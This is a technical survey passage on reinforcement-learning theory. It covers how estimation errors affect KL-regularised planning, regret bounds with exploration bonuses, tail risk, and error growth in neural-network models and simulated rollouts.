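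The loss equals the expected discounted sum of κ(s) = β KL(π̂(·|s), π*(·|s)) over the states that π̂ visits in the real environment. If the error in the action values, f = Q̂*−Q*, is small compared with β, then κ(s) is at most 3/(4β) times the variance of f across the actions in s, weighted by π̂. An error that is the same for every action in s therefore adds nothing to the loss.

Bounding f² by its largest value at each of about H steps gives only the looser bound of order H⁴/(βN) mentioned earlier. The error f at each step already includes the one-step errors that the agent will meet later, so this bound counts the same errors repeatedly. In the two-loop problem, the agent makes only one real choice, at the start. Each loop has a single action, so the variance of f across actions is zero there, but the looser bound still counts about H choices.

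Liu avoids this with a martingale identity. Let g = V̂*−V* be the error in the state values and ε = γ(P̂−P)V̂* the one-step error. The Bellman equations give

f = ε + γPg, and g(s) = (average of f(s,·) under π̂) − κ(s).

Now follow π̂ through the real environment. Let X_t be the difference between f(s_t,a_t) and its average over the actions in s_t, and let Y_{t+1} be the difference between g(s_{t+1}) and its expected value given s_t and a_t. Adding up the two equations along the trajectory cancels the intermediate g terms and leaves

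Σ γ^t [ ε(s_t,a_t) − κ(s_t) ] − g(s_0) = Σ γ^t ( X_t + γY_{t+1} ).

The terms X_t and Y_{t+1} are martingale differences along the trajectory. They have this property even though the planner reused its samples, because the dataset stays fixed and the randomness comes from the agent's new steps. They are therefore uncorrelated, which means that

Σ γ^{2t} E[X_t²] ≤ E[(left side)²].

The expected value of X_t² is the variance that determines the loss. The main term on the right is the square of a single sum of one-step errors, which is of order H × H²/N = H³/N by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the total-variance argument. Changing the weights from γ^{2t} to γ^t increases the bound by at most a factor of two, so the loss is of order H³/(βN). The proof also requires a bound on ε, which Liu gets from the absorbing-state construction with a grid of N+1 values between 0 and H.

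Liu's lower bound again relies on two loops that are hard to tell apart. With N samples from each, a learner can miss a difference in value of order √(H³/N). When e is at most of order min{H, H²/β}, the resulting loss matches the upper bound, even for learners that choose where to sample next based on earlier samples. A limit on e is necessary because π_ref never loses more than H³/(8β), so a learner needs no data when the penalty is very strong.

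The faster rate does not carry over to the problem without a penalty. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty can shift the optimum by up to βH log A. Keeping this shift below e requires β to be smaller than e, and then the sample requirement is again SAH³/e². The H³ dependence also relies on the generative model. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) gives a guarantee that grows with H⁷ for a similar objective learned from a fixed log of past episodes.

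### Why repeated visits cost a factor of H

Because P̂ is fixed, its error at a given state-action pair is the same each time a trajectory visits that pair. If the agent visits a noisy pair n times, the errors add up to n times one error, and the square of that sum grows with n². If it visits n different pairs once each, their sampling errors are independent, and the expected square of the sum grows only with n. With about H visits, the two squares differ by a factor of about H.

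Liu tested this on a two-loop problem by unrolling each loop into a chain of distinct states with the same continuation probability. Liu used an exact formula to compute βN times the loss for large N. As H rose from 20 to 160, this quantity grew about 600-fold with loops (as H^3.07) and about 70-fold with chains (as H^2.06). Simulations agreed closely with the formula for loops, and one check at H = 20 agreed for chains.

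A planner can also reduce the loss by sampling some pairs more than others. Liu derives the best allocation, which gives more samples to noisy pairs that the optimal policy often revisits. In the two-loop problem at H = 20, it reduced the measured loss by a factor of 2.57 compared with equal sampling. The allocation depends on the unknown environment, so the planner would first have to estimate it.

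In another simulation at H = 40, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of min{√(H³/N), H³/(βN)} for N between 100 and 30 million. The theorem guarantees much less, because it requires N to be at least 12,528H times a logarithm, which is more than most of the simulations used. The loss can also be far smaller in ordinary problems than in loops. In one random problem with 10 states, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, N times the loss was about 0.045, whereas H³/β is 1,000.

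### A simulator that stays wrong

All these guarantees assume that the samples come from the true P. Jia and Lan instead allow each row of the simulator's transition table to be off by up to τ in L1 distance. If a policy is within e of optimal in the simulator, its loss in the real environment is at most

e + 2γH²τ,

when the objective has no regulariser. The second term is twice the bound on the planning loss that follows from the simulation lemma, because Jia and Lan use a looser constant. At γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, it is 1.8. At γ = 0.99 it is 198, more than any policy can lose.

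Small simulator errors can cause large losses in value. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and two loops continue with probabilities 0.990 and 0.985, but the simulator uses 0.987 and 0.988. Then τ is only 0.006, yet even with unlimited samples a planner picks the worse loop and loses 9.9 out of about 50.

More samples help little once e is smaller than H²τ. Since e is of order √(H³/N), this happens once N exceeds about 1/(Hτ²). At H = 10 and τ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

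A reused P̂ is an inexact model with an L1 error of order √(S/N). Applying Jia and Lan's bound to it would bring back the factor of S that comes from bounding the whole distribution. The absorbing-state argument avoids this factor because the samples at one state are independent of those at the others. A simulator's errors need not be independent across states, and they may all make the same bad policy look better.

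With an inexact simulator, Jia and Lan's bound on the distance between the planned policy and the truly optimal one gains a second term. The Kullback-Leibler divergence in every state is now at most

5H log A + 44H³τ log A / e.

The simulator's error enters every update with the same sign, so its effect on the policy grows with the number of updates in an epoch. Resetting the policy to uniform at the start of each epoch keeps the first term from growing. But the step size doubles each epoch, and so does the bound on the simulator's effect. A smaller e requires more epochs, so the second term grows as e shrinks.

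The guarantee therefore gets worse if the planner optimises too precisely in a wrong simulator. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, the bound is 187 for e = 0.2 and about 3,080 for e = 0.01. For e ≥ 2H²τ, Jia and Lan simplify the bound to 27H log A, and the real loss is at most 2e, but they don't recommend a stopping point. Ordinary value iteration has no such guarantee, since its greedy policy can give the truly optimal action a probability of zero. But if a state has a single optimal action, the guaranteed probability of choosing it at e = 0.2 is only 2^{−270}, compared with 2^{−50} for an exact simulator.

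## How are the errors controlled when the agent gathers its own data?

An agent that learns by acting improves its model only where its policies take it, so it may never correct an early error that makes a good action look bad. Most algorithms with guarantees therefore add an exploration bonus to each estimated value. The bonus is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks with experience, so errors nearly always make an action look too good. With suitable bonuses, the total loss over K episodes grows only in proportion to √K for both greedy and mirror-descent updates.

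### Learning in episodes

The standard setting has K episodes of H steps. Every episode begins in the same state s_1, rewards lie between 0 and 1 without discounting, and each step h has its own transition table P_h. Before episode k, the agent chooses a policy π_k based on what it has seen so far. It then plays the episode, records the transitions and re-estimates the model. The regret after K episodes is

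R_K = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V*_1(s_1) − V_1^{π_k}(s_1) ],

where V_h^π is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode. Low regret also gives a good final policy, as Jamieson shows in *Online Reinforcement Learning*. If the expected regret is at most C√K and the agent picks one of its K policies at random, that policy's expected loss is at most C/√K.

In the two-loop problem, suppose the agent knows that loop 2 has a value of 4.81. A few unlucky samples lead it to estimate the continuation probability of loop 1 as 0.85 instead of 0.90, so it estimates the loop's value as 4.26 instead of 5.26. A greedy agent then chooses loop 2 in every later episode and never samples loop 1 again, so the error is never corrected. It loses 0.41 per episode, or 4,100 over 10,000 episodes. The opposite error would correct itself, because an agent that overrates a loop enters it and gets new samples.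 Favoring overestimates therefore helps an agent that can collect new data, although it harms a planner with a fixed dataset.

Random actions are a poor substitute for an exploration bonus. Jamieson gives the example of a combination lock, where the agent earns a reward only if it picks the one correct action at each of H steps. If each step offers A actions, an agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in A^H episodes, or about once in a million with two actions and 20 steps.

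### Splitting the regret into three terms

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, combine bonuses with mirror-descent updates. Their agent evaluates π_k by working backwards from the last step:

q_{k,h} = r_h + P̂_h v_{k,h+1} + b_{k,h} and v_{k,h}(s) = Σ_a π_k(a|s) q_{k,h}(s,a),

where b_{k,h} is the bonus. It clips q_{k,h} to lie between 0 and H−h+1, the most reward still available. The evaluation uses only transitions from before episode k, so the trajectory of episode k has no influence on v_k. The agent then updates its policy with step size η:

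π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(ηq_{k,h}(s,a)).

To see how errors affect the regret, let x_{k,h} be the amount by which q_{k,h} exceeds an exact Bellman update:

x_{k,h} = q_{k,h} − (r_h + P_h v_{k,h+1}).

Apart from clipping, this excess is the per-update error (P̂_h−P_h)v_{k,h+1} plus the bonus.

The loss in episode k is the sum of two gaps, V* − v_k and v_k − V^{π_k}. In any state, the gap between V* and v_k is

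V*_h − v_{k,h} = Σ_a π*(a|s) [Q*_h − q_{k,h}] + Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π_k(a|s)] q_{k,h}.

By the Bellman equation for Q*,

Q*_h − q_{k,h} = P_h(V*_{h+1} − v_{k,h+1}) − x_{k,h},

which contains the same gap one step later. Repeating the substitution up to the last step leaves only policy differences and excesses, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits.

For the gap between v_k and V^{π_k}, we follow the trajectory that the agent actually took. A similar equation holds:

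q_{k,h} − Q_h^{π_k} = P_h(v_{k,h+1} − V_{h+1}^{π_k}) + x_{k,h}.

The gap in a state is an average over the actions that π_k might choose, and each action's gap involves an average over next states. Replacing each average by the value at the action or state that actually occurred leaves a random difference with mean zero. There are two such differences per step. Adding everything up over all episodes gives

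R_K = Σ_{k,h} E*[ Σ_a (π*(a|s_h) − π_k(a|s_h)) q_{k,h}(s_h,a) ] + Σ_{k,h} ( x_{k,h}(s_h^k,a_h^k) − E*[x_{k,h}(s_h,a_h)] ) + M_K.

Here E* is the average over trajectories of the optimal policy, s_h^k and a_h^k are the agent's actual states and actions, and M_K is the sum of the random differences. We call the three parts the policy term, the model-error term and the trajectory noise. The formula is exact and holds however the agent obtains its estimates.

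A bonus is necessary because of the signs in the model-error term. A positive excess on the agent's own path adds to the regret, but it shrinks as the agent collects data there. On the optimal policy's path, a negative excess adds to the regret, and the agent may never go there to correct it, as happened with loop 1. If the bonus makes every excess non-negative, the optimal policy's part of the term can only reduce the regret, so we can drop it from the bound.

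### The policy term

For the policy term, Cai and colleagues use a standard property of the mirror-descent update. For values between 0 and H and any distribution p* over actions,

η Σ_a (p*(a) − π_k(a|s)) q_{k,h}(s,a) ≤ KL(p*, π_k) − KL(p*, π_{k+1}) + η²H²/2,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in state s. Summing over episodes cancels all the divergences except the first and the last. The first is at most log A if the agent starts from a uniform policy, and the last only helps. Over H steps, the policy term is therefore at most

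(H log A)/η + ηH³K/2.

The best step size is η = √(2 log A/K)/H, which gives H²√(2K log A). This part of the proof uses no probability and does not require accurate estimates.

It doesn't require the reward function to stay the same. Cai and colleagues let an adversary choose a new one for each episode, which the agent sees only as it acts, and compare the agent with the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose each episode has one step, and two actions take turns earning 1 while the other earns 0. An agent that picks whichever action earned 1 in the last episode earns almost nothing over 10,000 episodes, because that action earns 0 in the next one. Either fixed action earns 5,000. With the step size above, mirror descent keeps both actions' probabilities within 0.003 of one half and earns about 4,985.

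Cautious updates are unnecessary when the agent knows the model and the rewards are fixed, because greedy updates find the optimal policy within H episodes and the regret is at most H². When the model is unknown, the worst-case regret of any method grows at least on the order of √K, so cautious updates do not worsen the growth rate.

### The trajectory noise

The noise M_K is where Cai and colleagues use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. Since the trajectory of episode k has no influence on v_k, the random differences are martingale differences. There are 2HK of them, none larger than 2H in absolute value, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

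|M_K| ≤ 4√(H³K log(4/δ)).

Regret compares expected values, but the bonuses depend on actual visits, and this difference introduces noise. We have to bound this noise to connect the agent's expected errors to the number of times it has visited each state-action pair.

### The model error and the sum of the bonuses

If |(P̂_h−P_h)v_{k,h+1}| ≤ b_{k,h} for every pair, then the excess lies between 0 and 2b_{k,h}. The difficulty is that v_k depends on the same past transitions as P̂. In a problem with a small number of states, we can use the bound that holds for every possible v at once. In episodic form, the bonus is then

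b_{k,h}(s,a) = H√(SL/(2n)), with L = log(2KHSA/δ),

where n is the number of earlier visits to the pair (s,a) at step h.

It remains to add up these bonuses along the agent's path. Jamieson does this by counting visits. If the agent visits a pair n times at step h, the contributions 1/√i from successive visits sum to at most

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

At each step h, the visits to all SA pairs add up to K. The sum of their square roots is largest when the agent divides its visits equally, which gives √(SAK). Adding over the H steps,

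Σ_{k,h} 1/√(visits) ≤ 2H√(SAK).

This is the source of the √K in the regret. The estimate for a pair becomes more accurate as the agent visits it more often, and the pairs with poor estimates add few terms to the sum because the agent rarely visits them. The agent therefore doesn't need an accurate model of pairs that it has no reason to visit even under optimistic estimates.

The model-error term is then at most H²S√(8AKL), plus at most H²SA for first visits. The table shows each bound for S = H = 10, A = 2, δ = 0.05 and K = 100 million. The largest possible regret is HK, or one billion.

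| Term | Main tool | Bound | Value, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy term | Cancelling divergences | H²√(2K log A) | 1.2 |
| Trajectory noise | Azuma-Hoeffding | 4√(H³K log(4/δ)) | 2.6 |
| Model error | Bonuses and visit counts | H²S√(8AKL) | 209 |

Almost the whole bound comes from the model error, so a better bound on the trajectory noise would hardly change the total.

Cai and colleagues assume that P_h(s′|s,a) is a linear function of d known features of s, a and s′, with unknown weights. The number of states can be large. In each past transition, the value of the next state that occurred is a noisy measurement of its expected value, which depends on the weights. To keep the measurement errors at mean zero, the agent uses the value estimate from the episode in which the transition happened, not the current one. It then estimates the weights by regression and can apply them to the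 current v_k.

Cai and colleagues bound the regression error with a self-normalised inequality, which measures the error relative to the amount of data the agent collected in each direction. Azuma-Hoeffding does not suit this regression because the features of each measurement depend on the agent's earlier choices. With the self-normalised inequality, the regret is of order dH²√K, up to logarithms, even with infinitely many states. For an ordinary table, d is S²A, so this bound is larger than the one from counting visits by a factor of about S√A.

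### Greedy planning with UCBVI

The policy term is at most zero for a greedy agent, because π_k always picks the action with the highest q_{k,h} and no other policy can have a higher average q_{k,h}. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses this kind of planning in an algorithm called upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI. Before each episode, the agent runs value iteration in its estimated model with a bonus added to every state-action pair.

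Greedy planning also allows a smaller bonus. The agent's values only have to stay above V*, which doesn't depend on the samples. Suppose that v_{k,h+1} ≥ V*_{h+1}, which is trivially true after the last step. If the bonus is at least |(P̂_h−P_h)V*_{h+1}|, then

Q*_h = r_h + P̂_hV*_{h+1} + (P_h−P̂_h)V*_{h+1} ≤ r_h + P̂_hv_{k,h+1} + b_{k,h}.

So q_{k,h} ≥ Q*_h, and the same argument applies at step h−1. Jamieson uses Azuma-Hoeffding to show that the bonus b = H√(L/(2n)) is large enough for all pairs and episodes with probability at least 1−δ. In the case above, the bonus is 1.2 after 1,000 visits and 0.12 after 100,000.

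The number of visits to a state-action pair is random, but Azuma-Hoeffding needs a sum with a fixed number of terms. One solution is to imagine that the environment drew a list of next states for each pair in advance and reveals the next entry at each visit. The proof then applies the inequality to the first n entries for every n up to K and adds up the failure probabilities.

The smaller bonus does not cover the whole error in the agent's own values. What is left is (P̂_h−P_h)f, where f = v_{k,h+1} − V*_{h+1} depends on the samples. Using Bernstein's inequality for each next state separately, Jamieson bounds it by

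2H²S log(2S/δ)/n + (1/H)P_hf.

The first part shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so its sum over the visits grows only with log K. The second part multiplies the gap passed on to the next step by 1 + 1/H, and the product of these factors over H steps is less than e. The regret is of order H²√(SAK) + H³S²A up to logarithms, so the leading term has √S where the bound for all v has S.

Azar and colleagues assume the transition table is the same at every step of an episode, which lets them pool visits from different steps. With bonuses based on the range of the values, their regret bound is of order H^{3/2}√(SAK) for large K. With variance-based bonuses, it falls to H√(SAK), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

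These rates apply only after a long initial period. For the variance-based version, Azar and colleagues require at least H³S³A steps in total and SA ≥ H. With 1,000 states, two actions and H = 10, that is two trillion steps, although the transition table has only two million entries. The constants lengthen this period further, since the full bound includes the term 2500H²S²A(log(5H²SAK/δ))². Even with 10 states instead of 1,000, this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first six billion episodes.

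Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the initial period in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. For environments with a separate table at each step, their agent's regret is of order min{√(H³SAK), HK} up to logarithms for every K, which is the best possible rate in that setting. This improves on the trivial bound HK once K exceeds SAH, which is 200 episodes in the example with 10 states, before constants and logarithms. The agent recomputes its estimates only when a visit count doubles, which limits the number of different datasets that a proof has to consider. A union bound over these datasets can then replace the looser bound over all value functions.

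### Planning one step at a time

UCBVI updates the value of every state before each episode. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2019) show in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* that this is unnecessary. Their agent starts with every value at its maximum. At each step, it uses its stored values to look one step ahead, takes the action that seems best and updates only the value of its current state.

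Most stored values are therefore out of date, but they err only by being too high, which is harmless. Efroni and colleagues prove that when the agent knows the true model, the stored values never fall below V* and never rise. They also show that the gap between the stored value of the start state and the true value of the agent's policy equals the expected fall in the stored values during the episode, so a large loss requires a large expected fall. Since there are SH stored values and none can fall by more than H, the expected regret is at most SH², however many episodes the agent plays. With 10 states and H = 10, that is 1,000.

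With an estimated model, sampling errors make the regret grow as √K again. Efroni and colleagues apply one-step planning to EULER, an earlier algorithm with variance-based bonuses, and obtain the same regret rate as with full planning.

An agent can also learn without keeping a model. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) adds bonuses to ordinary Q-learning. On the n-th visit to a state-action pair at step h, the agent moves its estimate of the pair's value a fraction (H+1)/(H+n) of the way towards r + v(s′) + bonus, where s′ is the observed next state. It then discards the transition.

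As in ordinary Q-learning, a step of 1/n would give too much weight to outdated values. The larger step puts most of the weight on roughly the most recent 1/H of visits. These weights depend only on n, so Azuma-Hoeffding applies to the weighted sum of the errors in V*(s′), much as it does to the accumulated error in mirror descent. But averaging over fewer visits makes the sum noisier by a factor of about √H, so the bonus must be larger.

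The table uses the comparison by Efroni and colleagues and omits constants, logarithms and smaller terms. B is the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair. The numerical column assumes S = 1,000, A = H = 10 and B = 20.

| Method | Regret | Computation per episode | Example | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | H√(SAK) | BSAH | 2,000,000 | HS + BSA |
| EULER with one-step planning | H√(SAK) | BAH | 2,000 | HS + BSA |
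| Q-learning with variance-based bonuses | H²√(SAK) | AH | 100 | HSA |

Q-learning needs the least computation, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of H. A stored model lets the agent re-evaluate old transitions with its latest values, which Q-learning can't do because it has discarded those transitions. One-step planning keeps this advantage with a small fraction of the computation that full planning needs.

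### One trajectory without restarts

Some tasks never restart, so the agent has to learn from a single continuing trajectory. Each next state is still a fresh draw from P, so the sampling errors still have mean zero for a value estimate fixed beforehand. But the pairs the agent samples are no longer independent, because its current state depends on its previous one.

Suppose an environment has two states and switches between them with probability 0.01 per step. A trajectory of 10,000 steps then estimates each state's frequency about as precisely as 100 independent observations would. A short stretch of the trajectory may contain only one state, so an update based on it can be systematically wrong about the average over both.

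Earlier analyses of policy mirror descent mostly avoided this problem by using a generative model or by evaluating each policy to a set accuracy before changing it. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one trajectory and only one sampled Bellman update, averaged over a small batch, between policy updates. The old value estimate carries over to the next policy, and the paper bounds the resulting bias by induction over the updates.

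With a small constant step size, Li and colleagues need on the order of 1/e² samples, up to logarithmic factors, for an average loss of e over all the policies. With adaptive step sizes and batch sizes, the last policy achieves this accuracy and the bound no longer has a log(1/e) factor. These rates omit the dependence on the horizon H. The guarantees they list for policy mirror descent with a generative model range from H⁶/e² to H⁸/e², far above the H³/e² of the best value-based methods.

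Without discounting or episodes, H is undefined, so the mixing time t_mix replaces it. This is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect which states the agent visits. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, study an agent that minimises its long-run average cost per step and estimates action values from d features. From a single trajectory, the agent needs order dt_mix³χ³/e² samples to get its last policy within e of optimal with high probability, up to logarithms and approximation error. Here χ bounds how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the agent's policies do. The best earlier result had SAt_mix⁵ in place of dt_mix³ and held only on average for a randomly chosen policy.

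Arda and Eryilmaz separate the effect of the policy updates from that of the evaluation errors. If the step sizes grow fast enough, the bound on the loss is multiplied by 1 − 1/χ at each update until it reaches a floor set by the evaluation errors. If every estimated action value is within x of the truth, the floor is at most 2(χ+1)x. With χ = 5, the bound falls by 20% per update towards a floor of 12x. Larger steps make the bound fall faster without raising the floor, but more updates do not lower the floor, because this bound also ignores any cancellation between errors.

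The agent needs no exploration bonus because every policy is assumed to keep returning to every state. The difficulty of exploration is then hidden in χ. If the agent's policy visits an important state once in a million steps and the optimal policy spends half its time there, χ is at least 500,000.

### Rare runs with very large regret

Most of the regret bounds above hold with probability 1−δ for one δ chosen in advance. With δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may exceed the bound, and the regret in such a run can be as high as the maximum, HK. The agent may have seen such poor outcomes from the best action that it stops trying it, even with the bonus. If every failed run had the maximum regret, these runs would add 0.05HK to the average regret, a term that grows in proportion to K rather than √K.

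A smaller δ makes failures rarer and increases the bonus only slightly, but the guarantee still describes just one point of the distribution. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, cite Fan and Glynn's work on bandit problems, which have actions but no changing states. Fan and Glynn found that algorithms designed to minimize expected regret can have regret distributions with extremely heavy tails, so huge losses are rare but much more likely than one would hope.

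Khodadadian and Moharrami bound the whole tail for a version of UCBVI. They replace the logarithm in the bonus by a term μK^c, where μ is a positive constant and c is between 0 and 1, so the agent explores for longer. Let Δ be the smallest difference in value between the best action and a worse one, over all states and steps. For any x above H + m,

Pr(R_K ≥ x) ≤ exp( −(x − H − m)²/(2H³K) ) + SAHK exp(−2μK^c),

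where m is of order H⁴SA(S + K^c)/Δ. The first exponential comes from applying Azuma-Hoeffding to the trajectory noise. The second bounds the probability that the estimated model is ever further from the truth than the bonus allows. It doesn't depend on x, so beyond a certain point the bound stops falling. A variant whose bonus grows with the number of episodes played so far has a tail bound that keeps falling with x.

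With S = H = 10, A = 2, Δ = 0.4, μ = 1, c = 1/4 and a billion episodes, m is about 413 million, or 4% of the largest possible regret. The probability that the regret exceeds m by five million is at most about four in a million, and the second exponential is negligible.

The extra exploration raises the expected regret. Khodadadian and Moharrami's bound on it grows with K^c, whereas ordinary bonuses give growth with log K when Δ is positive. At a billion episodes, K^{1/4} is 178 and log K is 21. A larger c makes extreme losses rarer but increases the expected regret. Even the full distribution of R_K does not capture unusually low rewards from the policies the agent ran, because regret adds up the policies' expected values, not the rewards the agent received.

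## Do errors average out when the model is a neural network?

Neural network errors partly average out, at least in small problems where researchers can measure them exactly. But the guarantees so far cover tables and linear models, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the lack of convergence guarantees outside tabular problems among the field's practical weaknesses. A network's errors can keep the same sign for many updates. When an agent uses a network to simulate whole trajectories, small errors can also grow within a single trajectory.

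### Four assumptions that fail

The Azuma-Hoeffding argument requires each error to have mean zero given everything observed earlier. Neural networks break this condition in several ways, whether they represent the transition model or estimate action values directly.

A neural network's errors are often systematic, so averaging over updates does not remove them. For example, if two neighbouring states have true values of 5 and 0, a network that favours smooth functions may estimate them as 4.5 and 0.5 in every update.

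Errors also carry over because each update usually starts training from the previous network's weights and stops after a fixed number of steps. If those steps close only half of the gap between the network's output and its new targets, half of the old error remains.

The training data also overlap from one update to the next, because most agents store recent transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a buffer of 50,000 transitions and collects about 5,000 new ones between updates, so about nine tenths of the data stay the same. On average, it trains on each transition about 26 times.

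Finally, each new policy visits different states. Suppose the new policy has a 2% chance at each step of picking an action the old one would not have picked. Then 64% of 50-step trajectories contain at least one such action, and the states that follow it may be unlike the training data. The model's error in those states depends on how the network extrapolates, so more samples from the old states may not reduce it. A mirror-descent penalty limits this shift in a single update, but the shift can still become large over many updates.

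Correlated errors can still cancel, only more slowly. Let ρ be the correlation between consecutive errors at the same state-action pair, and suppose that it falls to ρ² after two updates, ρ³ after three, and so on. If all errors have equal variance, the variance of their weighted average, relative to that of a single error, is

(1−α)/(1+α) × (1+αρ)/(1−αρ).

The table gives the corresponding standard deviations.

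| Correlation ρ | α = 0.9 | α = 0.971 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 1 (constant error) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With strongly correlated errors, the agent needs a much longer memory for the same reduction in noise.

### An exact test on two control problems

Measuring a network's errors requires the true action values, which are unknown in most problems that call for a network. To obtain them, Davey and colleagues used ShinRL, a software library that represents small control problems internally as finite tables but gives the network ordinary observation vectors. They chose Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pendulum and balances it, and MountainCar, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill.

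In each update, a network learned action values over 5,000 training steps, using targets computed from the previous network. The policy update was exact. The Kullback-Leibler penalty had weight 1 and the entropy bonus had weight 0.03, which makes the memory weight α about 0.971. Davey and colleagues compared the largest entry of the weighted average of recent errors with the largest entry of the latest error. In both problems, when results were averaged over 50 runs, the weighted average's largest entry fell below the latest error's as the updates went on.

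So the errors were not just a constant bias, even with a reused network. But the test is too weak to show that they behaved like independent noise. At this α, averaging would leave 12% of the noise if the errors were independent and 86% if they had a correlation of 0.99, and either would be an improvement on the latest error. The test also compares only the sizes of errors, so it doesn't show how much reward the averaging gains.

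Pendulum and MountainCar have only a few state variables, so a network can see most of the relevant states during training. In larger problems it is more likely to extrapolate, and researchers usually have only the agent's score as evidence. Davey and colleagues compared scores for different numbers of stored networks on five MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with 20 runs per game. Their agent stores its most recent value networks and acts on a softmax of their weighted sum. With one stored network, which amounts to having no Kullback-Leibler penalty, training was sometimes unstable and performance could collapse. Scores rose almost steadily with the number of stored networks. Storing 100 networks matched the performance of keeping every network in most games, and storing 300 was practically indistinguishable from it in all five. In one game, storing 300 networks instead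 of one increased the running time only from 9.6 to 10.5 hours.

We would expect these results if errors also cancel in larger problems. However, a longer memory also makes the policy change more slowly, which may stabilize training by itself. We can't separate the two effects using scores alone.

Averaging also can't supply information missing from all the data. In the ordinary version of MountainCar, the agent with 300 networks failed almost completely, scoring −199, while a standard value-learning method scored −105. Davey and colleagues found that a uniformly random policy never reached the goal in five million steps, so the networks had no examples of reaching it to learn from. When the agent repeated each action for several steps during exploration, it solved the task.

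*StaQ* extends the averaging bound to policy iteration, where the agent evaluates each policy fully before changing it. The new bound also contains a weighted sum of evaluation errors, but it averages some of them over the actions of the next policy, which depends on those same errors. Errors with mean zero can therefore leave a bias, as they can with greedy updates. The published proof derives its inequality in only one direction but states it for the absolute value, so it needs another step to cover overestimates. The version with limited memory must store at least 84 networks when α = γ = 0.9 and about 1,580 when both are 0.99.

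### How errors grow within a simulated trajectory

If the network is a transition model, the agent can use it to simulate trajectories, often called rollouts, in which the errors in each prediction carry into the next.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* derives its bound on this growth, for deterministic dynamics, one step at a time. Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the model, and let d_t be the distance between the true state s_t and the predicted state ŝ_t after both have followed the same actions for t steps. Adding and subtracting f(ŝ_t,a_t) gives

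d_{t+1} ≤ |f̂(ŝ_t,a_t) − f(ŝ_t,a_t)| + |f(ŝ_t,a_t) − f(s_t,a_t)| ≤ e + Ld_t.

The first term is a new one-step error of at most e. The second is the old error, which the true dynamics amplify by at most L, their Lipschitz constant. Since d_0 = 0, the next distances are at most e, e + Le and e + Le + L²e, and in general

d_t ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^{t−1}).

| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
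| 5 | 4.5e | 5e | 5.5e |
| 50 | 18e | 50e | 209e |
| 200 | 20e | 200e | 346,000e |

The dynamics hardly matter over a few steps, but over 200 steps a 5% change in L in either direction determines whether the error stays bounded or the prediction becomes useless. The derivation also assumes that the one-step error stays below e at every predicted state. This may no longer hold once the predictions have drifted away from the training data, even if the model was accurate on every training state.

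Discounting helps only if it outweighs the growth. If the reward changes by no more than the distance between two states, then summing the bounds on d_t with weights γ^t gives a value error of at most

γe / ((1−γ)(1−γL)), provided that γL < 1.

At γ = 0.99, this sum is about 1,660e for L = 0.95 and 9,900e for L = 1. It diverges for L = 1.05. If the policy reacts to the predicted state, the actions differ too, which effectively increases L. This is why *On Training in Imagination* needs such a restrictive condition on the policy.

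These worst cases are far from typical. *On Training in Imagination* tests its version of the bound, which includes reward errors, on 525 combinations of environment, policy and imperfect model. The bound held in all of them, and its median ratio to the actual error was 29 in linear control problems with a quadratic reward and 286 in a synthetic benchmark.

Reducing e itself can take a lot of data. In a synthetic environment from the same paper, the squared error of the learned dynamics shrank in proportion to the number of samples raised to the power −0.11, so halving it would take about 545 times as much data. The squared error of the learned reward shrank with a power of −0.96, so halving it took about twice as much data. These exponents depend on the network and the environment.

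Simulating more trajectories doesn't solve the problem either. *On Training in Imagination* considers an agent that estimates from K independent trajectories how its expected reward changes with its policy. If the rewards have a systematic error, the mean squared error of this estimate is

(variance of one trajectory's estimate)/K + (size of the bias)².

Random noise in the rewards affects only the first term, so it averages out as K grows, while the second term stays the same. The result is about rewards, but errors in the dynamics have a similar effect, because all trajectories simulated with one network share that network's errors.

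### Short rollouts move the error to the value estimate

A simple remedy is to keep simulated trajectories short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues (2019) start them from states the agent has actually visited and run them for only a few steps. Each restart resets the accumulated error to zero. With L = 1.05, the error bound is 5.5e after five steps, instead of growing to 346,000e. Janner and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the policy's real performance, but the worst-case form of this bound is highest with no simulated steps. They justify short rollouts by measuring how well their models generalise to new policies.

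A short rollout still needs a value for its last state. After h steps, the agent's target for the starting action is

r̂_0 + γr̂_1 + … + γ^{h−1}r̂_{h−1} + γ^h q(ŝ_h,a_h),

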